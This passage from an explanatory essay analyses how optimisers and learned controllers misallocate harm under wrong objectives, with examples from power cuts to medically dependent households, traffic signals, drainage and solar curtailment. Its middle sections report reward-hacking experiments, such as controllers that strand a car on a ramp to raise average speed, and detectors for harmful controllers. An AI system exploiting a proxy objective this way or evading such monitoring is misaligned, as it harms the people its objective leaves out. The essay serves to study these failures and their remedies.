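When the program picks the feeders, it cuts power to somewhat more dependent households than a random choice would. If dependent households are scattered at random, most feeders have between 7 and 13 of them, and a few have 15 or more. Each dependent household lowers its feeder's total weight by 0.01, so the program picks the feeders that have the most. The added harm is limited because every feeder also carries at least 970 or so ordinary households.

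Household switches remove that limit. The program spares every dependent household if its weights are correct, but with the wrong weights it disconnects all 1,000 of them first, then makes the remaining 9,000 disconnections among ordinary households.

The last row shows the effect of precision without optimisation. A utility that uses the same household switches but chooses households by lot cuts off about 100 dependent households, the same as with random feeders. The switches therefore add harm only when an optimiser chooses which households to cut off.

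Omitting medical need does no harm by itself either. If the program weighted every household equally and broke ties at random, the result would again be about 100. The harm comes from the 1% difference, and because nothing else distinguishes the households, a difference of a thousandth of a percent would produce the same list. If dependent households had instead bought 1% more electricity, the program would have spared them all, even though a weight of 1.01 is far below the correct weight of 100.

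Compared with a lottery, correct weights prevent 9,900 units of harm, while wrong weights add 89,100, nine times as much. A lottery cuts off only a tenth of the dependent households, so correct weights can spare only that tenth, while wrong weights can cut off the other nine-tenths. If the utility had to cut off half the city, the gain and the loss would be equal. A utility that sees more than a one-in-ten chance that its weights run the wrong way should therefore expect less harm from a lottery.

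A register of medical customers could repair the program, but only if it were nearly complete. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that only 40% of survey respondents with an equipment user at home said that person was registered with a utility for outage warnings. That figure represents 25 respondents. If the invented city's register protected the same share, 400 of its 1,000 dependent households, the program would cut off the other 600, for a total harm of 69,400. The register would need to list 900 households for the program to do as well as a lottery.

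### Why the program cuts all or nothing

The program's objective is linear. It multiplies each household's cut by that household's weight and adds up the results, so halving a cut halves its contribution to the total. The only constraint is that the cuts must total 10,000 kilowatts.

If the meters could also dim a household to any level between full supply and none, the program would still disconnect 10,000 households completely rather than take a little from everybody. Suppose a plan partly cuts two households, with weights of 0.99 and 1. Moving a watt of the cut from the second household to the first lowers the total, and so does moving each further watt, until the first has no power left or the second has its full supply back. If the weights are equal, the move leaves the total unchanged. Repeating this for every such pair leaves at most one household partly cut. A shortage of 10,000.5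 kilowatts, for example, would leave one household at half power.

George Dantzig published the general solution in 1957, which is to rank the customers by weight per kilowatt and cut them in that order until the total reduction is large enough. Real networks have more constraints, such as the capacity of each line, and each added constraint can leave one more customer partly cut, but most customers still keep all their power or lose all of it.

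The alternative in the invented city would be to take 100 watts from every household. Someone with an oxygen machine could probably keep it running on the remaining 900. The program scores that plan at 9,999 and the plan that disconnects every dependent household at 9,990. It selects the disconnections because their score is lower, though by less than a tenth of a percent. With the same error, an objective that counted the square of each household's cut would take about 101 watts from each dependent household and 100 from each of the others. Fairness terms, which some of the optimisation studies in a later section use, can also spread the loss.

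Over ten days of shortages, the program would also disconnect the same 1,000 dependent households every day, because their weights never change. A daily lottery would disconnect the average household once over the same period.

### When a better or worse estimate matters

Real households differ in many ways, and real estimates of harm are neither perfect nor perfectly backwards. A formula covers the cases in between. Suppose the utility estimates the harm of cutting off each household and disconnects the tenth with the lowest estimates. If true and estimated harm jointly follow a bell curve, the mean true harm among the chosen households differs from the city's mean by

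−1.755 × Cov(true, estimated) / SD(estimated)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when households with high estimates tend to have high true harm, and negative when they tend to have low true harm. SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In a bell curve, the lowest tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, and each unit of estimated harm comes with Cov/SD² units of true harm. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

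Plant and animal breeders use the same formula with the sign reversed, since they keep the best candidates. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, write the expected gain as the product of the selection intensity, the standard deviation of true merit, and the correlation between true merit and the breeder's index. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* gives the intensity as 1.76 when breeders keep a tenth of the candidates and 2.06 when they keep a twentieth. Likewise, when a utility has a smaller shortage, fewer households lose power but the selection intensity is higher.

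Selection has less effect when it picks whole feeders instead of single households. If a feeder groups m unrelated households, averaging divides the covariance by m but the standard deviation by only the square root of m, so the effect shrinks by a factor of the square root of m. Suppose true harm has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the estimates. Choosing single households then lowers the mean harm of an outage by about 8.8 units, while choosing feeders of 1,000 households lowers it by about 0.28. If the correlation is −0.5, mean harm rises by the same amounts. By the nested-set argument, finer control can't hurt when the objective is right. The formula also shows that, under a bell curve, finer control amplifies the benefit of good estimates and the harm of bad ones by the same factor.

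The formula fits the invented city well at the level of feeders, where it predicts a harm of about 25,400 under the wrong weights. It fails for single households, where it predicts an increase of about 173,000 over the lottery, nearly twice the true figure, and predicts a total harm below zero with correct weights. Medical dependence is a rare yes-or-no condition, so its distribution is far from a bell curve unless many households are added together. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa used graphs and statistical tests to check that their index values followed a bell curve in a real dataset of 247 plant lines. A utility's estimates of medical harm would probably fail such a check.

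The formula also shows how much the figure of 109,000 depends on the artificial assumption that households are otherwise identical, which lets even a small error dominate the ranking. Suppose instead that yearly purchases vary between households with a standard deviation of 50% of the average. If dependent households still buy 1% less, the program cuts off about 104 of them, only four more than a lottery would. If they bought 30% less, it would cut off about 250.

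Dean and Asmussen identified a group of mostly low-income urban renters, about 7% of households with medical devices, who had almost no backup power. Nearly 58% of them had received a disconnection notice within the past year. If a program cut power to households with unpaid bills first, many of these people would be near the top of its list.

Selecting the best individual animals has sometimes worsened the trait that breeders wanted to improve. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which the best individuals did well at the expense of their companions. When researchers selected individual flour beetles for larger populations, the next generation's population was smaller. When individual quail were selected for body weight in groups of 16 unrelated birds, weight declined slightly. Selecting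 whole groups by their average avoids this problem, because the average includes the damage that animals do to each other. Feeders give weaker protection, because they dilute a wrong ranking but correct it only if the feeder's total happens to record something that the household figures miss.

### Noise and the optimizer's curse

An estimate can also be wrong without being biased. Suppose each estimate is the true harm plus random noise that is unrelated to true harm and has the same spread for everyone. The covariance between estimated and true harm then equals the variance of true harm, which can't be negative. Choosing by these estimates is therefore at least as good as a lottery, and finer control still helps.

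The harm will be greater than the utility expects, though, because the households at the bottom of the ranking are partly those with the least harm and partly those whose harm it underestimated most. If true harm has a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has one of 20, the chosen tenth appears to have about 39 units less harm than average but really has about 8 units less. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated its size for a choice among three options in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. When all three are equally good, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 they had first published, but the decision-maker picks the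 best option 73% of the time. The shortfall grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about two standard deviations for 30 equally good ones.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the result, not bad decisions. For a utility, it is therefore mainly a reporting problem. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways to correct over-optimistic estimates and finds that cross-fitting, which chooses an option with one part of the data and evaluates it with another, works best when the options are similar.

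Gelman's point needs a qualification when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of which had four times as much estimation error as the rest. The charity with the highest estimate came from the noisy half 93% of the time. Ignoring the noisy half saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate from all 30. Picking the highest estimate from all 30 still beat picking at random, because both halves were equally good on average.

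A shortage can lack that safeguard. In the invented city, suppose the utility estimates the harm to ordinary households exactly, but its estimates for dependent households are unbiased with a standard deviation of 100 around the true value of 100. About 160 of the 1,000 estimates fall below 1, and the program cuts those households off first. A lottery would have cut off 100 dependent households. If the program used the same estimates to choose whole feeders, it would cut off only about 65, because many of the errors would cancel. Unbiased noise can therefore cause a net loss, and finer control can make it worse, when the households with the most to lose are also the hardest to assess.

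Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards its prior expectation, and moving noisier estimates by a larger fraction. In titotal's simulation, the reliable estimates keep 80% of their distance from the prior expectation and the noisy ones keep 20%. Ranking all 30 together then gives the best results. The method requires knowing how large the errors are, and titotal points out that real evaluators seldom see the true values they would need to measure those errors.

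### When dependent households live close together

Feeders protect people by mixing them with others, so the protection depends on where people live. Statisticians measure this kind of grouping with the intraclass correlation. In plant breeding, a value of one means that family fully accounts for a plant's performance, and zero means that family makes no difference (Molenaar, Boehm and Piepho, 2018, *Phenotypic Selection in Ornamental Breeding*). For a utility, the feeder takes the place of the family.

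If the intraclass correlation is r, both for true harm and for the estimates' errors, the effect of choosing single households shrinks by a factor of

√([1 + (m − 1)r] / m)

when the utility chooses feeders of m households instead. The term in square brackets also appears in Ellen and colleagues' formula for group selection, where r is the relatedness of the animals. With 1,000 households on a feeder and no clustering, the factor is about 0.03. An intraclass correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 0.10, so more than three times as much of the effect gets through, although the feeder still removes about 90% of it.

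Moving the dependent households around the invented city shows the same thing without the bell curve:

| Where the 1,000 dependent households live | Harm, feeders by wrong weights | Harm, feeders by correct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | about 25,000 | about 15,000 |
| 50 on each of 20 feeders | 59,500 | 10,000 |
| 100 on each of 10 feeders | 109,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, nine out of ten households on the affected feeders are still ordinary and the intraclass correlation is only about 0.09, yet feeder switches now do exactly as much harm as household switches. Clustering also improves the good outcome, because the utility can find ten feeders with no dependent households. At this level of clustering, replacing feeder switches with household switches changes neither outcome.

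People who use medical equipment cluster to some extent. In the New York survey, 70% of respondents with an equipment user at home lived in multi-family buildings, compared with 54% of other respondents, and they were more likely to have low incomes. *Power Outages And Power-Dependent Home Medical Equipment In The United States* found statistically significant clusters of high equipment use in national data from 2017 to 2022. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* identifies counties in Arkansas, Louisiana and Michigan that combine heavy equipment use with frequent outages of eight hours or more. But a county contains many feeders, and its average could be the same whether equipment users are spread evenly or concentrated in a few buildings. A utility would have to count the users on each feeder to learn how much its feeders protect people,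 and a register that misses more than half of those users would give a poor count.

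## Simulation experiments with traffic and drainage controllers

The program in the invented city always found the list with the lowest score because its problem was simple enough to solve exactly. A controller that learns by trial and error might never find one with the lowest score. Researchers can test this by training a controller in a simulator, deliberately giving it a wrong objective and recording the true score separately.

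### Nine wrong objectives

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published the most direct test of whether a more capable controller does more harm under a wrong objective. They tested controllers on four simulated tasks: driving a few cars among human drivers on a highway; setting social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, during the COVID-19 pandemic; giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes; and playing Riverraid, an Atari game about a plane flying over a river.

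The researchers wrote nine proxies for these tasks, trained controllers on each proxy, and scored those controllers on the true objective. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the controller's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Did the true score fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
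| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises health costs too lightly | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
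| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, and in four of those cases the controller's behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. The other four proxies were wrong but did no harm as networks grew. Whether a proxy does harm can depend on how the controller is made more capable. With the Riverraid proxy that penalises jerky movement too lightly, larger networks caused no harm, but longer training did so after an early period in which the proxy and true scores moved together.

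In the best-known case, a car has to merge onto a highway, and the proxy objective measures speed instead of commuting time. Controllers with small networks merged the car, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

Stopping a merging car can raise the average speed of traffic. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 25 metres per second, and if another car merges, all 21 will travel at 23. If that car stops instead, the other 20 stay at 25 and the average over all 21 cars is 23.8, even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

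A proxy can look good beforehand and still fail in this way. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the proxy and the true score in most of their tasks, including ones where reward hacking occurred. Only the merging task with the speed proxy had a negative correlation, which they measured on the behaviour of their own trained controllers. Even this proxy looks reasonable under ordinary driving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, simulated cars that drive roughly as people do and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes.

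Some of the other failures are more open to dispute than the stopped car because they depend on what one counts as the true objective. In the COVID-19 simulation, controllers with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may be politically damaging. In the insulin task, they took the patient's expected costs as the true objective, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used enough extra insulin to raise the total cost. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true objective and a proxy that favours saving money.

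### The rounding test

Pan and colleagues also tested precision directly. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the controller's acceleration output to the nearest multiple of a number ε. With an ε of 0.5, a command of 0.7 becomes 0.5, while with an ε of 0.1 it stays at 0.7. They compared controllers with different values of ε while keeping the network size fixed.

Finer rounding gave the controllers more precise control. The proxy score stayed about the same, but the true score fell because the controllers' plans were worse for drivers. In the equation from the section on mathematical models, nearly all of the change in true score therefore came from the gap.

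Rounding does not change the number of controlled cars, the frequency of decisions or the approximate range of accelerations, so the test separates granularity from the properties that usually rise with it in a real utility. Still, it supports the loss claim only weakly.

The experiment with rounded accelerations used only one environment and one network size. Behaviour in these tasks can change abruptly at some network size, so a larger or smaller network might have given a different result. The results are also not evidence about moving a power grid's control from feeders to households, because that move changes whom the grid can act on separately.

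The cause of the drop is also uncertain. A car that can only brake hard or not at all can still block a ramp by stopping, so finer rounding may have made the harmful behaviour easier to learn rather than newly possible.

In the merging task, the loss falls on the people stuck on the ramp, which fits the concentration claim. But Pan and colleagues reported average scores and did not measure who was harmed, so their results cannot show whether finer rounding put the loss on fewer drivers.

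### Detecting a bad controller

Abrupt changes make monitoring difficult because tests on a slightly weaker controller may not reveal them. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect harmful controllers without using the true score. They started with a trusted controller that had a small or medium-sized network and behaved acceptably. They then ran a second controller in the simulation and measured how much its actions differed from those the trusted controller would have taken in the same situations. One detector used the average difference over a run, and another used the range between the largest and smallest differences.

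Each detector was scored by how often it gave a harmful controller a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The results below use the Hellinger distance, one measure of difference.

| Task | Harmful controllers | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, narrow scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
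| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked well in every case. The average was nearly useless in the task with the stopped car, and the range did little better than guessing when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. A third detector, which averaged a different measure, scored 45.2% on the COVID-19 task, slightly worse than chance.

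The samples are also small. In the first task, seven harmful and three acceptable controllers make only 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly adds about five percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the controllers by their true scores and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

These results are only indirectly relevant to the detection claim. They show that a harmful controller can be hard to recognise from its actions, but Pan and colleagues did not test whether finer rounding made recognition harder.

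### What later experiments have varied

The rounding test was published more than four years ago, and a brief search found no later experiment that varied action precision, decision interval or the number of actuators while keeping a wrong reward fixed.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) lengthened the decision interval from 32 to 128 milliseconds. One method kept most of its performance, and the others lost more. One would expect this loss if the objective is right, but the experiment did not compare a proxy with a true objective.

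Pan and colleagues found a broader trend of more capable controllers exploiting a wrong objective more, but it does not hold everywhere. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluated AI coding agents on software tasks with both visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. Greater capability can help an agent work out what its designers intended as well as how to exploit their mistakes. However, these results compare different models and do not show what happens when the same model gets finer control.

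Researchers have mostly used Pan and colleagues' tasks to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised a controller for bringing about situations that rarely arise under human-like driving, such as a car that waits forever on a ramp. They defined the true score as the total commuting time of all vehicles with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better:

| Controller in the merging task | True score, in thousands |
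|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

A controller that optimised speed alone did about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the penalty, a controller using the same wrong proxy beat human-like driving and achieved over 80% of the improvement possible with the true objective. It kept its fine control of acceleration, so coarser actuators are not the only protection against a wrong objective, at least when the designer has a record of acceptable behaviour to compare with and can tune the penalty.

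Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach by training a controller to do well under the worst true objective that has a given correlation with the proxy. Across five simulated environments, their controllers had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

Another approach is to correct the proxy itself, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) did in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A judge picked the better of two simulated runs, one from the current controller and one from a reference controller, and the method learned a correction to the proxy from these choices. The repaired proxies produced controllers that outperformed the reference in all four environments, including traffic. But the judge was a program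 that chose according to the true objective, with some random error. A human judge would have to notice the stopped car, which would be harder if the display showed only the highway.

### Rewards that ignore how long someone has waited

The same problem arises with traffic signals, even when nobody deliberately chooses a wrong proxy. Designers of learned signal controllers usually want short travel times, but travel time depends on many decisions, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Designers often reward short queues instead.

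Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, explain that minimising queue length ignores how waiting time is distributed among vehicles. Adding up the queue length at every second gives the total waiting time of all vehicles, so ten cars that wait 10 seconds each count the same as one car that waits 100 seconds. A controller that minimises this total can leave a single car on a side road at a red light for as long as there is enough traffic on the main road.

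Their remedy penalizes each extra second more heavily the longer a vehicle has already waited. A vehicle that waits w seconds adds w + αw² to the total penalty, where α sets the weight of fairness. With an α of 2, the ten cars in the example add 2,100 points and the single car adds 20,100.

The experiment simulated one intersection between a major road and a minor road. Setting α to 2 instead of 0 clearly reduced both the longest wait and the 95th-percentile wait. On the minor road, the fair controller and a well-known queue-based rule performed best, while a hand-written rule that counts waiting vehicles left some drivers waiting much longer.

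Raeis and Leon-Garcia's second design defined fairness in a way that favoured the major road. It gave each road a share of the traffic through the intersection, weighted 1.5 to 1 for the major road, to protect that road's steady flow from bursts of traffic on the minor one. The controller protected the flow, and average waits on both roads were shorter than under the two older methods.

### Does fairness make the average worse?

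Adding a fairness term to a traffic controller's objective should raise the average wait, because a controller that minimises only the average wait must have the lowest average if it learns well. The increase can be small, however. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared two controllers at a simulated intersection with eight lanes. Over 20 runs, the fair controller raised the average wait from 420.72 to 427.05 simulation steps, or 1.5%, and spread the waiting much more evenly across the lanes.

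In a larger experiment, fairness did not seem to reduce performance. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs. In place of traffic lights, self-driving cars decide whether to stop or go as they reach an intersection, and the human drivers behind them have to follow. They compared an earlier learned controller, which has no fairness term, with their own, which penalises unequal queues, as the share of self-driving cars varied from 40% to 90%.

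The measure of neglect was the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on some approach to an intersection exceeded 60 seconds. The maximum possible was 500 seconds, the length of the measurement.

| Share of self-driving cars | Neglect without fairness term (seconds) | Neglect with fairness term (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 437 | 243 |
| 50% | 344 | 255 |
| 60% | 270 | 229 |
| 70% | 272 | 196 |
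| 80% | 330 | 192 |
| 90% | 375 | 140 |

Islam and Li's experiment comes closest to testing the effect of adding actuators under an incomplete reward. Adding self-driving cars first reduced neglect and then increased it when the reward had no fairness term, but reduced neglect almost steadily when the term was included. This suggests that extra actuators help more when the objective includes the people who might be neglected. The evidence is only suggestive because adding self-driving cars also increases control authority, and the experiment was not designed to separate that effect from the effect of having more actuators.

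Islam and Li's controller also had shorter average waits than the earlier one, by 11% at the lowest share of self-driving cars and 33% at the highest. This does not prove that fairness adds no delay, because their controller also penalises risky moves and receives extra information about possible conflicts, and conflicts between cars can cause delays. At the highest share, its safety system overrode 2.85% of its decisions to go, compared with 20.58% for the earlier controller.

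Ordinary traffic lights, the coarsest control in the comparison, did worst. At least one approach had an average wait above 60 seconds throughout the 500 seconds. The average wait across the network was only 7.1 seconds, so someone looking only at that figure would have missed the blocked approach. Finer control reduced this neglect even with an incomplete reward, which counts against a general rule that more precise control worsens the effects of a wrong objective.

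### People and lanes outside the reward

None of the rewards in these signal experiments account for pedestrians. Raeis and Leon-Garcia protect them with a minimum green time of seven seconds, but their major road has six lanes, which would take a pedestrian 15 seconds to cross at 3 metres per lane and a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second. The controller may often keep the light green for longer, but only because cars are waiting, and Raeis and Leon-Garcia do not report whether people could cross.

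A fixed limit can protect road users whom the reward leaves out. Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one controller for 25 simulated intersections. Every 25 seconds, it picks an intersection and can move three seconds of green time from one direction to the other. The reward counts queues only in the straight-ahead lanes, so shortening a left-turn queue does not increase it. But the controller cannot shorten the left-turn phase, which is fixed at eight seconds, and it must give each direction at least 30 seconds of every 100-second cycle. Both limits restrict the controller's authority, and they would work equally well if it could adjust the signals in steps of a tenth of a second.

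Li and colleagues also compared a reward that penalises queues with one that combines congestion and travel time. The controller shortened queues compared with leaving the signals alone, and average travel time fell markedly when the reward included it. Neither reward penalises queues of up to 10 vehicles, and both multiply the penalty for queues of 25 or more by ten. This discourages severe congestion, but nine cars could wait indefinitely on a quiet street without affecting the score.

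The weights in a reward can matter as much as the measures it includes. Alemzadeh, Moslemi and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Traffic Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewards combining queues, waits and other measures are highly sensitive to the weight of each. They also note that a shorter minimum green time makes the signal more flexible, but a longer one makes learning more stable.

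### What traffic simulators leave out

All these results depend on simulated drivers, who follow fixed rules. Real drivers stuck behind a stopped car on a ramp would honk, drive around it or call the police, so a city would probably learn of the problem quickly. A side road that gets a green light two minutes late each time would attract less attention. Simulations can therefore exaggerate how long an obvious failure would last, and they show little about whether anyone would notice a subtle one.

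Alemzadeh and colleagues note that training simulators often lack physical precision. Li and colleagues used a simplified simulation mode that runs nearly 100 times faster than one that models each vehicle's movements in detail. Islam and Li counted waiting time only within each intersection's control zone, which has a radius of 30 metres, so a car stuck farther back in the queue added nothing to the average wait.

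Simulations also usually assume perfect sensors. In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that most learned signal controllers assume complete data from every lane, although real detectors fail and often cover only part of a road. They trained controllers to cope with missing data on two road networks in Hangzhou, partly by sharing information between neighbouring intersections. Without such a safeguard, a controller that reads missing data as zero would treat a lane with a broken detector as empty, so even a correct reward would have the same effect as one that omits the lane.

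### How a drainage reward can decide who gets flooded

Stormwater and sewer controllers open and close gates to store water during a storm and release it later. Their designers have to choose how to score a failure, and much can depend on that choice.

Suppose a storm brings 600 cubic metres more water than ten identical basins can hold. If one command moves all ten gates together, each basin overflows by 60 cubic metres. If the controller can move each gate separately, it can still spread the overflow evenly, but it can also send all of it to one basin.

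| What the reward penalises | Penalty if all ten overflow | Penalty if one overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Total overflow | 600 | 600 |
| Number of basins that overflow | 10 | 1 |
| Sum of the squared overflows | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| Overflow at the nine basins with sensors | 540 | 0, if the tenth overflows |

With the same gates, a drainage controller can adopt opposite plans depending on its reward. Penalising the number of overflowing basins leads it to flood one neighbourhood, while penalising the squares of the overflow volumes leads it to spread the water evenly. If the reward depends only on total overflow volume, the controller has no reason to prefer either plan, so chance during training could determine which one it learns. If a sensor is missing, the controller earns the highest reward by flooding the unmeasured area.

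Flooding one basin can be the right choice. If that basin borders a park and the other nine border houses with basements, the controller can prevent nearly all the damage, but only if it commands each gate separately. The reward would have to account for what stands next to each basin.

These figures illustrate an incentive but are not evidence of how learned drainage controllers behave. The example also gives the controller too much freedom, because water flows downhill and a gate can only hold it back or let it through. To find out whether a controller would learn to flood one neighbourhood, researchers would have to train it on a model of a real pipe network, compare shared with separate gates under the same reward, and record the overflow at each location as well as the total.

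## Optimisation studies of power cuts and solar curtailment

Optimisation studies largely avoid the uncertainty over which plan a learning controller will find. Researchers specify an objective and a model of a power network, and a program called a solver searches for the plan with the best score. If that plan leaves one town without power, the cause must be the objective, the model or the physical limits of the network.

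### The plan that cuts the least power

A network model includes the places where power enters or leaves the grid, called buses, and the lines between them, along with how much each line can carry, how much each generator can produce and how much each bus needs. The solver can change whatever an operator could, such as which lines are live or how much power each home's solar panels export. Physical laws are included as constraints. For example, the power flowing into a bus must equal the power used there plus the power flowing out. Studies of long-distance grids often use a simplified version of these laws that ignores line losses and voltage changes, because the exact equations take much longer to solve.

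The simplest objective is to minimise unserved demand. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, applied it to a standard 14-bus test network under 9,765 different combinations of five broken lines. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every load loses the same amount of power and 1 when the whole loss falls on a single load, and found an average of 0.86. The average on a second index was equivalent to the entire loss being split between two or three loads.

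Some of this inequality is unavoidable, since no plan can supply a town whose lines are all broken. But the objective adds to it, because a plain total does not favour plans that spread the loss.

Giving some loads priority does not solve this. When Sundar and colleagues doubled the weight on losses at two loads, those loads' average share of the total loss fell from 15.8% to 9.8%. But the average Gini index barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85, because the weights moved the outages to other loads.

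### Solar homes at the end of the line

Rooftop solar systems raise the local line's voltage when they export power, and excess voltage can damage appliances. In *The Added Value of Coordinating Inverter Control*, Lusis, Andrew and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of preventing this with inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Under local control, each inverter reads its own voltage and follows a fixed rule. It first absorbs reactive power, a back-and-forth flow that can lower the voltage without delivering energy, and then reduces its output. Under coordinated control, a central program collects readings from every home and sets all the inverters together to minimise the sum of curtailed power and line losses. It is allowed to curtail only the surplus that a home would export, so every household can still run on its own panels.

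They simulated a summer day on a 114-node neighbourhood network, placing the solar systems in different ways. On overhead lines with 95 mm² conductors, coordination raised usable solar output by 2% on average and by up to 5% for some placements. The gains were smaller with thicker cables because these caused fewer voltage problems. But with solar panels on 80% of homes, some customers had up to 20% more curtailment than under local control, while others had none.

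The program tends to curtail the homes farthest from the transformer that links the neighbourhood to the wider grid, because each kilowatt a home exports raises the voltage roughly in proportion to the resistance of the wire it travels through. Suppose home B is five times as far along the line as home A, and the voltage at B is too high. Curtailing B by 1 kilowatt lowers that voltage as much as curtailing A by 5 kilowatts. Equal cuts would take about 0.83 kilowatts from each home, or 1.67 in total, so the program puts the whole cut on B. Curtailing B also reduces line losses more, since its power heats more wire on its way to the transformer.

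At high levels of solar power, line losses outweighed curtailment. At these levels, coordination on the 95-square-millimetre line curtailed more energy in total than local control, but its line losses were so much lower that more usable energy remained.

To spread the loss, Lusis and colleagues added a fairness term that penalises differences in the fraction of surplus each customer loses. With a small weight on this term, output was reduced at homes near the transformer so that distant homes could export more, and overall losses stayed below those of local control. Larger weights increased the energy lost. Lusis and colleagues also suggest keeping the most efficient plan and paying customers for the power they would have exported, an amount the central program can calculate.

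Both systems adjust every home separately, but they differ in whether anyone optimises across homes, so the comparison does not isolate granularity. Gebbran, Mhanna and colleagues (2021) note in *Fair Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources with Volt-Var Control and PV Curtailment* that mandatory local rules often unfairly curtail solar output from homes at the end of a line, as does coordination that pursues only efficiency.

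Coordination can even make curtailment less concentrated on a few homes. *Reducing the Unfairness of Coordinated Inverter Dispatch in PV-Rich Distribution Networks* (Lusis, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) models 12 households at midday. Coordinated control needed about half as much curtailment as local control. When solar output was 8.2 times local demand, local control cut the output of the six most distant homes to zero, while coordinated control left all six with some output. One likely reason is that this study's objective included the square of each home's curtailment, which favours spreading the cuts, whereas the other study's objective added up the kilowatts.

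Adding a fairness term to the 12-household model sometimes lowered total curtailment too. The original objective also penalised line losses and reactive power, so it curtailed distant homes before the voltage limit required it. The fairness term counteracted this, and the network could hold 13% more solar capacity before any home had to be curtailed.

### The same inverters with three objectives

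In *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks*, Vassallo, Benzerga and colleagues (2024) kept the actuators fixed and changed the objective. They used a learned controller instead of a solver and tested it over about eight months on a simulated line with 20 solar homes. All three versions of the controller eliminated every voltage violation.

| What the objective included | Solar output curtailed |
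|---|---|
| Voltage | 44% |
| Voltage and size of control actions | 5.6% |
| Voltage, size of control actions and fairness | 18% |

The first version did not optimise for saving energy, so it held the voltage far closer to its target than necessary. It also spread the loss fairly evenly, probably because it curtailed every home so heavily. The second version wasted much less energy but often concentrated the loss on a few homes.

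Pursuing fairness more than tripled the total loss. If the third version had spread its cuts perfectly evenly over the eight months, a home would have gained from the change only if it had been losing more than 3.3 times the average. It is unclear whether any home had been losing that much, because Vassallo and colleagues measured inequality separately for each 15-minute step and did not report each home's total.

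The definition of fairness also affects how much solar power is curtailed. In *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, de Nijs and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for ten households under several definitions. When they judged fairness over a whole day, a controller trained to protect the household with the lowest exports curtailed more than twice as much as one trained to limit the largest cut.

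### Choosing which lines to switch off in fire weather

Power lines can start wildfires, so utilities in dry regions switch some of them off in dangerous weather. The usual method is to switch off every line whose local risk exceeds a threshold. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, instead chose lines for the whole network together, by minimising

α × (share of demand cut) + (1 − α) × (share of fire risk remaining)

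The weight α ranged from 0.3 on the most dangerous days to 0.6 on the safest. Suppose switching off a line would remove 2% of the fire risk and cut 2% of demand. With an α of 0.3, the reduction in risk outweighs the lost power and the line goes off, but with an α of 0.6 it stays on.

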